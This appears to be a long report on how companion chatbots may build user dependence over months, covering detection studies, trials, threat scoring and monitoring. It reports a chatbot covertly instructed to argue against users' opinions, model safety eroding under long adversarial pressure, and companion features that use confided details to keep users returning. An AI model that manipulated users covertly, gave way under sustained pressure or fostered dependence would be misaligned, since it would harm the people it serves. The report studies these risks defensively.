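A team that doesn't know the recovery rate should write down a range and check whether its conclusion changes within that range. In the illustration it does, because people eventually pass the threshold if they recover by less than 8% a day, but not if they recover faster. The notation can therefore represent accumulation, but the numbers have to come from studies of real users.

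### Finding the signs in transcripts

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to measuring such a level from conversations. They studied donated transcripts and found signs of overreliance in most conversations but in fewer than one user message in ten. The study used a Taxonomy of Relational Risks that lists 14 such behaviours and 35 relational harms.

They then tested whether three open language models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could detect the behaviours. They ran the models on their own computers to keep the conversations private. They gave the model each message along with up to five messages before it and five after. The main measure was F1, which is high only if a detector finds most real cases and raises few false alarms. A perfect score is 1. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up scored 0.70 or better. Claims that the chatbot was uniquely able to meet the user's needs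 were among the easiest to detect, at 0.957. Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion was the hardest of the 12 to detect, at 0.70.

These scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of many set-ups scored on the same conversations. The models completely missed the other two behaviours, which were returning to the chatbot compulsively and saying that there was no need to talk to anyone else. Coders had found only one example of the first and five of the second, too few to show much about how hard they are to detect. But these two behaviours best describe the man's later months, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that identifying compulsive return requires evidence from more than one session.

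False alarms would also be a bigger problem in a real app. The test sets contained one real case for every four other messages, but in the full collection, emotional dependence appeared in only about 1.4% of users' messages. If a detector found 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of other messages, 80% of its alerts would be correct on the test sets, but fewer than 20% would be correct in the full collection.

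A detector that sees eleven messages at a time can at best find the harm added each day, and somebody would still have to add up the results, including the errors. When the man's conversations grow from half an hour to two hours, a detector with a steady error rate will raise about four times as many false alarms, so a simple count would rise even if nothing else about him had changed. The share of flagged messages avoids this problem but doesn't reflect how much longer he is talking, so a company would have to track both.

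No single behaviour reliably occurred with harm. After examining the 12 conversations that contained harm, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that behaviours mattered more in combination, for example when someone both depended on the chatbot and let it judge their feelings. One participant felt guilty about not making enough time for a romantic companion. In the 15-minute farewell experiment, guilt did not explain why people stayed, so it may be one of the effects that take longer to appear, though one case can't establish that.

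The study can't show how harm builds up, because the median dated history covered only about 0.1 days, too short to estimate a recovery rate or tell whether someone's dependence was rising. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that safety researchers adopt "a longitudinal unit of analysis", which means tracking how reliance changes over time instead of scoring separate messages.

Doing this inside a company would mean analysing people's most intimate conversations for months. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such monitoring could become surveillance, or that a company could use the results to increase engagement. The man's dependence score would also be a good predictor of whether he would answer a reminder, so the team that sends reminders should not be able to see it.

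### What a language model carries forward

A language model's replies can also become less safe as a conversation goes on. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of a language model play a user who kept pressing for something harmful, while a separate classifier labeled each reply safe or unsafe. They tested three open models on two harmful requests. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. Eleven messages after the opening request, 38% to 61% were safe, and after 101 messages, 15% to 44% were.

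Later in the long conversations, the replies continued to get worse even though the simulated user's messages generally became safer, so harder pressure from the user does not fully explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the text it reads before each reply and make further concessions more likely. They acknowledge that the classifier can rate a message as harmless even when it still serves the original aim.

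Here the state variable is the conversation history, and starting a new conversation clears it, whereas a companion app sells a character that remembers earlier conversations. The study's figures don't transfer to the man, because he is not trying to break the character's rules and the study did not test memories carried between sessions. The companion team could run its own version with little effort, though. It could have a simulated user mention skipping an evening with colleagues on the first night, and again after a hundred nights of stored memories, then compare the replies.

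### Four weeks of daily conversation

Only studies of people can show whether dependence itself builds up. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose.

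The researchers did not assign how long people talked beyond the minimum. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who talked for longer ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. This result is the most relevant to accumulation, but it is a correlation. Longer use may have increased dependence, people who were becoming dependent may have talked for longer, or both may have happened, as they would if the loop in the illustration is real.

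The random assignments give better evidence about design. At a given amount of daily use, people in both voice groups were less dependent than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics were less dependent than people who chose their own. But voice users talked for longer, perhaps because of the voice, so comparing people with equal daily use may remove part of the effect of being assigned to voice.

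Average daily use hardly changed over the four weeks, which is slight evidence against a spiral of growing use. But most participants used the chatbot little more than the minimum, and nobody averaged close to the man's two hours a night. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one.

Another trial tested repeated exposure more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internals to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

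In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues interpret these changes as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimated that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

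Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. This doesn't match the illustration, in which dependence rises fastest at the start. Participants may have been growing more attached throughout and noticed it only in the last week, or they may just have disliked the ending.

The results for conversation topic fit gradual growth better. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information more than doubled.

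Kirk and colleagues also gave 1,506 other people a single conversation and surveyed them a month later. One conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship, whereas a month of such conversations raised it by about 6 points compared with a cold version. This suggests that repetition matters, but the comparison is weaker than those within each study because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

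Attachment grew without a measurable loss of health. After four weeks, people who used the warm and cold versions had similar scores for emotional health, loneliness and social contact. The 21-day trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. A company that finds attachment rising should therefore not assume that harm is rising too. In the illustration, too, dependence can increase for weeks before it passes the threshold, and for some people it never does.

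In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory mattered less than the companion example assumes. Letting the model use earlier conversations made no difference to how likeable or engaging people found it, or to their emotional or social health, although it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend. By contrast, *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day study of 992 people, found that personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information. Neither study shows whether memory would have more effect when used to start conversations, as in the ten o'clock reminder, than when used only to inform replies.

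### What remains after a year

The recovery rate is the number researchers know least about. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. Of these, 69 had been in a group that used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk about personal struggles, stress and similar subjects. The other 45 had used AI as usual. The first group reported growing attachment during the experiment but showed no measurable increase in dependence. A year later, the two groups did not differ detectably on any of the main measures.

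This is reassuring about five weeks of moderate use, but it doesn't show how fast people recover, because recovery can be measured only after dependence has risen. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The people who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to report a mental-health condition, so the study may have lost some of the people most likely to struggle.

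Suh and colleagues had more success predicting who would later find their use hard to control. People with stronger motives for using AI at the end of the experiment, whether escape, company, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use a year later. This link depended more on whether they used AI to manage their feelings than on how often they used it. If that is right, the daily addition depends on what someone uses the app for, and a team that records only minutes will misjudge it. However, the researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and one sign of problematic use is turning to AI to relieve anxiety, so the two measures probably overlapped. Serious problems were also uncommon, with only seven of the 114 people scoring above the midpoint of the scale.

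A larger study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 people who already used the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. People who used chatbots more intensely at the start used them more for companionship a year later and shared more personal information with them. People who began by seeking companionship later used chatbots more intensely. These links fit a loop in which dependence leads to more use.

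They also fit a simpler explanation, that some people are inclined to use companions heavily and still are a year later. Two surveys can't separate the explanations, because neither recorded what happened between them. Half the participants had already used the service for more than a year when the study began, so any early growth in their use was long over. About a quarter of those who returned for the second survey had stopped using the service, which shows that leaving is common.

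People who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The man's experience fits this pattern, but the associations were small. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so loneliness may have come before the heavier use. Only 37% of the original participants returned, and heavy users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a correction can't fully replace the missing answers. They recommend three or more surveys or continuous records of use.

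### When small doses do not add up

The best evidence against assuming that small influences accumulate comes from politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it. For eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used the ordinary version, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

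Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

One reason is that people rarely received the message. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people with the covert version never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But low exposure isn't the whole explanation. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the message had about 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet their opinions shifted no more. A passing mention may be too weak to have much effect, however often a chatbot repeats it.

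The experiment also provides conflicting evidence about how quickly people recover. Among people whose last natural opening for the topic came within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was nearly three times the overall figure, which suggests that it faded within days, though Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison is not causal. In a separate test, people discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. If that effect faded at a steady rate, it lost about 2.4% a day, slower than in either column of the illustration. This figure is rough because the later measurement was imprecise, but recovery that slow would leave time for repeated doses to add up.

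There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over from opinions to attachment. A chatbot can argue about basic income only when the subject arises, while a companion can be warm in every reply. The covert chatbot argued against people's existing views, and they noticed at least slightly, rating it as more biased and being less willing to keep using it. The companion, by contrast, gives the man the comfort he came for. Growing attached to a character also gives a person a reason to come back the next evening, while someone who changes their mind about basic income has no particular reason to raise it again.

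The experiment should still make a companion team more cautious. Many people would have found it plausible beforehand that eight weeks of subtle influence would do more than one conversation, and the team's story about the man is plausible in the same way. The researchers also criticise earlier persuasion studies for guaranteeing a level of exposure that people seldom get in ordinary life. The same criticism applies to the attachment trials, which paid or instructed people to talk to an AI every day. People who use a companion by choice may stop when it becomes dull.

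There is moderate evidence that attachment can grow over several weeks, but weak evidence that ordinary use then pushes many people past some harmful level. This justifies including a level of attachment and a time horizon in the threat model, but not assigning values to them.

### A study that could measure recovery

A trial that followed new users for six months could measure the daily addition and the recovery rate. Researchers would recruit people before their first session, since much of the growth may come early. They would randomly assign features that might add to dependence, such as personal reminders or pleas to stay, and measure dependence, sleep and time with other people every week. One group would use no companion and another would use a more responsibly designed one, because Knox and colleagues' definition of harm requires both comparisons.

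The trial would also need planned breaks. While someone uses the app every day, a steady level of dependence could mean that each day adds little, or that each day adds a lot and the person recovers quickly. During a break nothing is added, so the drop in dependence shows how fast the person recovers. In the illustration, a person who loses 5% of their dependence each day would keep about 49% of it after two weeks away, and a person who loses 10% each day would keep about 23%. This gap is much easier to detect than the one between them after their first week. The researchers should also end people's access on different dates, to separate the effect of long use from sadness about the study ending.

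If dependence builds up, it should rise over the first weeks, level off higher in the group with reminders, and fall by a similar percentage in each week of a break. If people simply differ in how much they like companions, heavy users should stand out from the first few days and change little afterwards. If the daily effects are too weak or fade too quickly to add up, the groups with and without reminders should have similar levels of dependence throughout the six months.

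The trial would have to be large. If about 6% of people develop serious difficulty, as in the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, a trial of 2,000 would include roughly 120 such people across all its groups. The researchers would also need a rule for withdrawing participants whose sleep or social life deteriorated, and that rule would make the worst outcomes harder to observe. A companion company already has the users and records for such a trial, and could use it to test its own reminders before offering them to everyone.

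## How relational risks can be ranked and a threat model checked

A company that can't yet measure how fast dependence builds still has to choose which threats to fix before release. Security teams usually choose by scoring threats, but most scoring methods assume there is an attacker.

### Scoring two threats with DREAD

The simplest method multiplies likelihood by impact. If a team rates both from 1 to 5, a threat with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5 scores 10, just ahead of a threat rated 3 on both, which scores 9.

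DREAD, a Microsoft method that Michael Howard and David LeBlanc described in their book *Writing Secure Code*, uses five scores instead. Damage is how much harm an attack would do. Reproducibility is how easily the attacker could repeat it, and exploitability is how little skill or equipment it takes. Affected users is how many people it would reach, and discoverability is how easily somebody could find the weakness. *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a textbook chapter, rates each from 0 to 10 and adds the ratings, so the worst possible threat gets 50.

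The table applies those scales to two threats to the companion app. One is a flaw that lets anybody read another subscriber's memories by changing a number in a web address. The other is the ten o'clock reminder, which uses what the man confided the night before. The reminder has two columns because sensible people could read the scales differently.

| Score | Memory leak | Reminder, strict reading | Reminder, generous reading |
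|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 8: outsiders read users' data | 0: the company loses nothing | 8: it hurts the man about as badly as a leak would |
| Reproducibility | 10: the trick works every time | 0: the same reminder leaves most people unharmed | 10: the app sends one every evening |
| Exploitability | 10: it takes only a web browser | 0: nobody exploits anything | 10: it takes no skill at all |
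| Affected users | 10: all of them | 2.5: it harms a few | 10: everyone gets reminders |
| Discoverability | 10: the flaw is visible in the address bar | 0: the harm is hard to notice | 10: the reminder is on every user's screen |
| Total | 48 | 2.5 | 48 |

The leak is easy to score except for damage, where the scale assigns 8 to "non-sensitive user data" and has no entry for anything as private as a father's illness. A team could defend either total for the reminder, so DREAD doesn't help the team decide whether to act.

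Exploitability is meaningless when nobody exploits anything, and reproducibility loses most of its meaning. Discoverability raises a security flaw's risk score because an attacker will find a flaw that is easy to find, but a relational harm is more dangerous when it is hard to notice, because it goes on for longer. The detection score in FMEA suits relational harm better because it rises as a failure gets harder to detect.

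Damage and affected users carry over with some changes. The damage scale starts at "No damage has been caused to the organization", so the team would have to rewrite it to measure harm to the user. The team would also have to count the people who receive the reminder separately from those it harms.

LeBlanc defended DREAD on the grounds that its five factors are largely independent, according to eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?* That isn't true of the reminder, because in the generous reading reproducibility and exploitability are both scored on the app sending it automatically. That one fact therefore adds 20 points to the total.

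DREAD has critics within security too. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, objects that it adds up numbers without defining their scales, which makes a judgement look like a calculation. The textbook's scales partly fix this, but Shostack + Friends' *The DREAD Pirates* raises other problems. Raters disagree about what separates a 6 from a 7, which matters a great deal if the team fixes everything above an average of 6.5. The discoverability score can also rise from 1 to 10 in a day if somebody publishes the flaw. Microsoft's product documentation page *Threat Model Analysis* still suggests ranking threats by the five categories.

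In *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications*, Tete (2024) used DREAD to rate threats to a medical assistant as high, medium or low. The final ranking includes only damage, reproducibility and exploitability. If a team building a companion AI copied this shorter version, it would lose the score for affected users, one of the two most worth keeping.

### Whether impact should come first

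In its 2026 guidance on AI systems, Microsoft argues against ranking threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. A severe but unlikely threat can get a low score that way, even though something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. Microsoft would instead rank threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. For a rare but severe failure, the company might rely on human review, while a frequent one needs automatic controls.

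This rule would stop a team from dismissing the man's case just because most users are fine. But it works best when a threat has one impact, and the reminder affects people differently. In an invented example, a million people receive it. For 900,000 it is welcome or makes no difference, 90,000 lose twenty minutes of sleep a night, and 10,000 end up like the man. If the team rates the reminder by its typical effect, it will never fix it. If it rates every feature by the worst thing that could happen to anyone, nearly all of them will rank at the top.

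The team could instead give the reminder two rows, one for severe isolation and one for lost sleep. Microsoft's rule works well for the isolation row but would put lost sleep near the bottom, even though those 90,000 people together lose 30,000 hours of sleep every night. Multiplication would account for that total. A team could therefore rank severe harms by impact alone and mild ones by their total across all users.

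The team also has to decide whether to measure likelihood per user or per conversation. In the example, 1% of users come to severe harm within six months. If every user talked to the app nightly, that would be about one case per 18,000 conversations, which sounds much rarer. The share of users is the better measure because no single conversation contains the harm.

### Adding duration and reversibility

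*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists 66 kinds of harm and argues that their severity should also depend on how long they last and whether anyone can undo them. DREAD includes neither duration nor reversibility, and both matter for slow harm.

But their categories are too broad to use directly. Medium-term harm lasts from one to ten years, so the man's whole six months would count as short-term. They also rank eleven categories by irreversibility and put social or relational harm ninth, because people can sometimes repair a relationship even if full trust doesn't return. A team can't use that ranking to judge how hard it would be for this man to make up with his sister.

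It would be more useful to score each loss separately, counting from the day he stops using the app. The entries below are guesses, with the leak included for comparison.

| Loss | How long it might last | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription fees | Until the company refunds them | Yes |
| Sleep | Days or weeks | Mostly |
| Evenings with colleagues | Months, if they have stopped inviting him | Partly |
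| Closeness to his sister | Months or years | Perhaps |
| Privacy, after a leak | Permanently | No |

Dependence might fade fairly quickly. In the earlier illustration, if a person's dependence had levelled off at 0.8 and then fell by 5% a day, it would be back below the harmful level by the tenth day. His friendships could take much longer to recover, so a company that measured only dependence would underestimate the damage. The leak is the least reversible harm, which is a good reason not to let concern about relationships lower the priority of ordinary security.

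Khan and Prithula also describe "meta-harms", which are features of how harm develops, such as delay, feedback loops and small harms that become serious across a population. They give no formula for combining any of this into a score. Adding everything up would probably repeat DREAD's mistake, so a team would do better to read the entries side by side.

### When the same feature helps other users

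Users lose nothing when a company fixes a leak, because only the intruder benefits from it, but removing the reminder would take away something some users enjoy. Shostack + Friends complain that DREAD ignores the cost of a fix, and that a team may leave a top-scoring problem unfixed if it is in a key feature, such as macros in Microsoft Office. For a companion app, the team would also have to weigh the comfort other users would lose.

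Some of the most detailed accounts of that comfort come from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 of the forum's top-ranked posts. The model classified 25.4% as describing a clear net benefit to the poster's life, 3.0% as describing a clear net harm and 2.4% as describing a mixture. The other posts, more than two-thirds of the total, contained too little information to judge. Of the posts that could be judged, about 83% described a net benefit and 10% a net harm.

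Posters mentioned reduced loneliness in 12.2% of posts and help through a crisis in 4.2%. One person with borderline personality disorder found human company exhausting and wrote that talking to the AI left them more energy for human friends. The man had the opposite experience, though both used a chatbot for comfort.

The results for human relationships, which matter most in his case, are much less one-sided. Posters reported improvement in 3.1% of posts, damage in 2.0%, and neutral or mixed effects in 4.0%. Some of the damage came from relatives' reactions to hearing about the AI partner. Emotional dependency came up in 9.5% of posts, about three times the share that reported net harm, so most of the posts that mentioned it can't have reported a clear net harm.

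These figures are weak evidence of how many users benefit. The forum exists to support people in AI relationships, and those who gave up on one may have left. The top-ranked posts are also the ones other members liked. If companions helped as many people as they harmed, but those they helped were eight times as likely to write a popular post, the forum would still show roughly this ratio of benefit to harm. The researchers repeated the classification with a second model, which agreed only moderately with the first.

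The share of posts on a topic also doesn't measure the share of people it applies to. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight companion communities, using search terms that favoured talk of relationships and attachment, yet only 45% of the posts were about the poster's own relationship with a bot. Forum posts are good evidence that certain benefits exist. A team can use them to list who would lose from a fix, but it needs other data to count those people.

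The same user can be both helped and harmed, so a team cannot simply divide its users into those two groups. The man in the example slept better in the first month, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a survey of chatbot users in which stronger attachment was associated with greater wellbeing but also with a less clear sense of self.

Before weighing one group against another, the team should check whether the benefit depends on the harmful part. A generic "good evening" reminder might comfort people nearly as much as a question about their sick father. If the generic reminder doesn't, the two groups' interests do conflict. The company could then leave personal reminders off by default and ask people who turn them on, every month or so, whether they still want them.

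### Where support becomes overreliance

Ranking also depends on what counts as harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the usual test for factual answers, whether someone accepted a wrong one, has no equivalent for emotional support. At least four other thresholds for harm are possible.

| Possible line | When the man crosses it | Whom it could misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Month 6, at two hours a night, or earlier with a lower limit | Someone who talks that long and is doing well |
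| Exclusivity | Months 4 to 6, as he drops his colleagues and then his sister | Someone housebound who had few people to talk to anyway |
| Lost autonomy | Month 6, when he thinks of cancelling and gives in | Someone who freely changed their mind |
| His own later judgement | Perhaps only after he has left | Someone still too attached to imagine stopping |

Nguyen and colleagues reject intensity as the test for overreliance because somebody would have to decide how much emotional support is too much. Their definition includes the next two lines in the table. They also worry about who gets to decide, since labeling someone overreliant carries assumptions about how people ought to find comfort. A mistaken label would matter most to people with few other sources of support.

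Relying on the user's own judgement avoids much of that problem, but that judgement may come too late, and dependence can distort it. A company could reduce both risks by asking people at sign-up what they want from the app and how much of their evening they want to spend on it. It could ask again after a week's break, when they have some distance. If the man said in week one that he wanted company until he had settled in, the app could remind him of that in month four without imposing anyone else's idea of a good life.

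The team can set different thresholds for different purposes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses need stronger evidence, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a drastic one. Two hours a night might justify showing the man his total. Signs of exclusivity could prompt the character to ask about his sister. Locking him out would require much stronger evidence, because a mistaken lockout would cut someone off from support they value.

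### Checking the work before release

Shostack's fourth question is "Did we do a good job?" His 2008 paper lists some checks Microsoft used, such as whether the diagrams match the finished code, whether the team considered STRIDE for each element, and whether every threat has a countermeasure. He also says it wasn't obvious what to measure to tell whether a threat model had achieved its goals. Tete answers the question in one sentence, saying that continuous threat modeling, security testing and feedback are in place.

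A team building an AI companion could pass all of Microsoft's checks with a threat model that leaves out users' sleep and friendships. The team also has to test how the product behaves.

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests one way of doing this. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment to a character. The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. In ten, the user formed a parasocial relationship with the chatbot, in ten the chatbot only flattered the user, and ten contained neither. After every message, a Claude model read the conversation so far and judged five times whether it was parasocial. The researchers compared three rules for when to block a conversation.

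| Rule for blocking | Parasocial conversations caught, of 10 | Flattering ones wrongly blocked, of 10 | Ordinary ones wrongly blocked, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five votes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At least three votes | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Any vote | 10 | 9 | 3 |

The perfect score in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. A detector that wrongly blocked one in ten harmless conversations would still have about a 12% chance of making no mistakes in a sample of 20 harmless conversations. In the companion app, that detector would interrupt a contented user about 18 times in 180 nights. Models from the same company also both wrote and judged the conversations, which may have made them unusually easy for the judge to recognise.

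The bigger problem is that the parasocial conversations were easy to recognise within about three messages. In one, the user wrote in their first message that the chatbot was the only source they still trusted. The man wrote nothing like that in the first month. The researchers prefer the strictest rule partly because a missed case only delays detection until the next message, but that reasoning fails if no single evening looks bad enough to flag. Their method also processes about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot, so running it every night would be expensive. The study is a reasonable first test of whether a model can recognise blatant attachment, but not of whether it can detect a slow decline.

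Tests with simulated users over many sessions come closer. Steenstra and colleagues ran an average of about four sessions for each pairing of simulated patient and AI therapist. *BeliefShift* (2026) contains 2,400 simulated histories, each with 10 to 50 sessions at least a day apart, but it tests how beliefs change over time, not emotional dependence.

A companion team could also use parts of other benchmarks. *LifeSide* (2026) gives each simulated user a long series of life events that the AI can learn about only through conversation. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether stored memories make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The team could write a life in which colleagues keep inviting the user out and a sister keeps calling, simulate 180 evenings of conversation with and without stored memories, and count how often the character encourages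 each kind of contact. As with the simulated patients, this would show whether the character's replies drift, but not how they affect a real person.

### Watching for harm after release

A team can only find out whether its threat model was right by monitoring real users, which intrudes on their privacy. Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context so that a company can trace a failure to its source. In a companion app, those logs hold intimate details about users and about people who never agreed to be recorded, such as the man's father. Nguyen and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, telling users about the monitoring and giving them control over it. Any record of which users seem dependent is also a new data store on the data-flow diagram, so the team should run STRIDE on it.

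The company can do much of the checking without reading conversations. It already knows when people use the app and for how long, and it can ask a random group of volunteers about their sleep and friendships. If a harm affects 1% of users, a representative group of 500 would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. The company could then ask a few people for permission to read particular conversations. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people in trouble may not answer, so the results will probably underestimate the harm.

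The team should write down what it expects before release, because afterwards almost any result can seem to fit.

| What the team measures | What it expected | What would show a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep and time with other people | Reminders change neither | People with reminders sleep less, or see fewer friends, than a randomly chosen group without them |
| Why people leave, or why they tried to and stayed | The threat model covers every common reason | Several people describe a harm that isn't in it |
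| How severe cases come to light | The company's own checks find them within a month | A relative or a journalist finds them first |
| Pressure to stay, after a fix to the cancellation screen | It falls | It returns somewhere else, such as in notifications |

The company needs the group without reminders for comparison, because a lonely man in a new city might have withdrawn from people anyway. The surveys also have to include people who stopped using the app, or the company would never learn whether they recovered.

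Return visits, renewals and a lack of complaints can't show that the threat model worked, since the man kept coming back and never complained.

A threat model can also be too pessimistic. If personal reminders make no difference to anyone's sleep or friendships after six months, and the study was large enough to detect a meaningful effect, the team overrated that threat. It could then offer the reminders more freely to people who like them and spend its time on something else.
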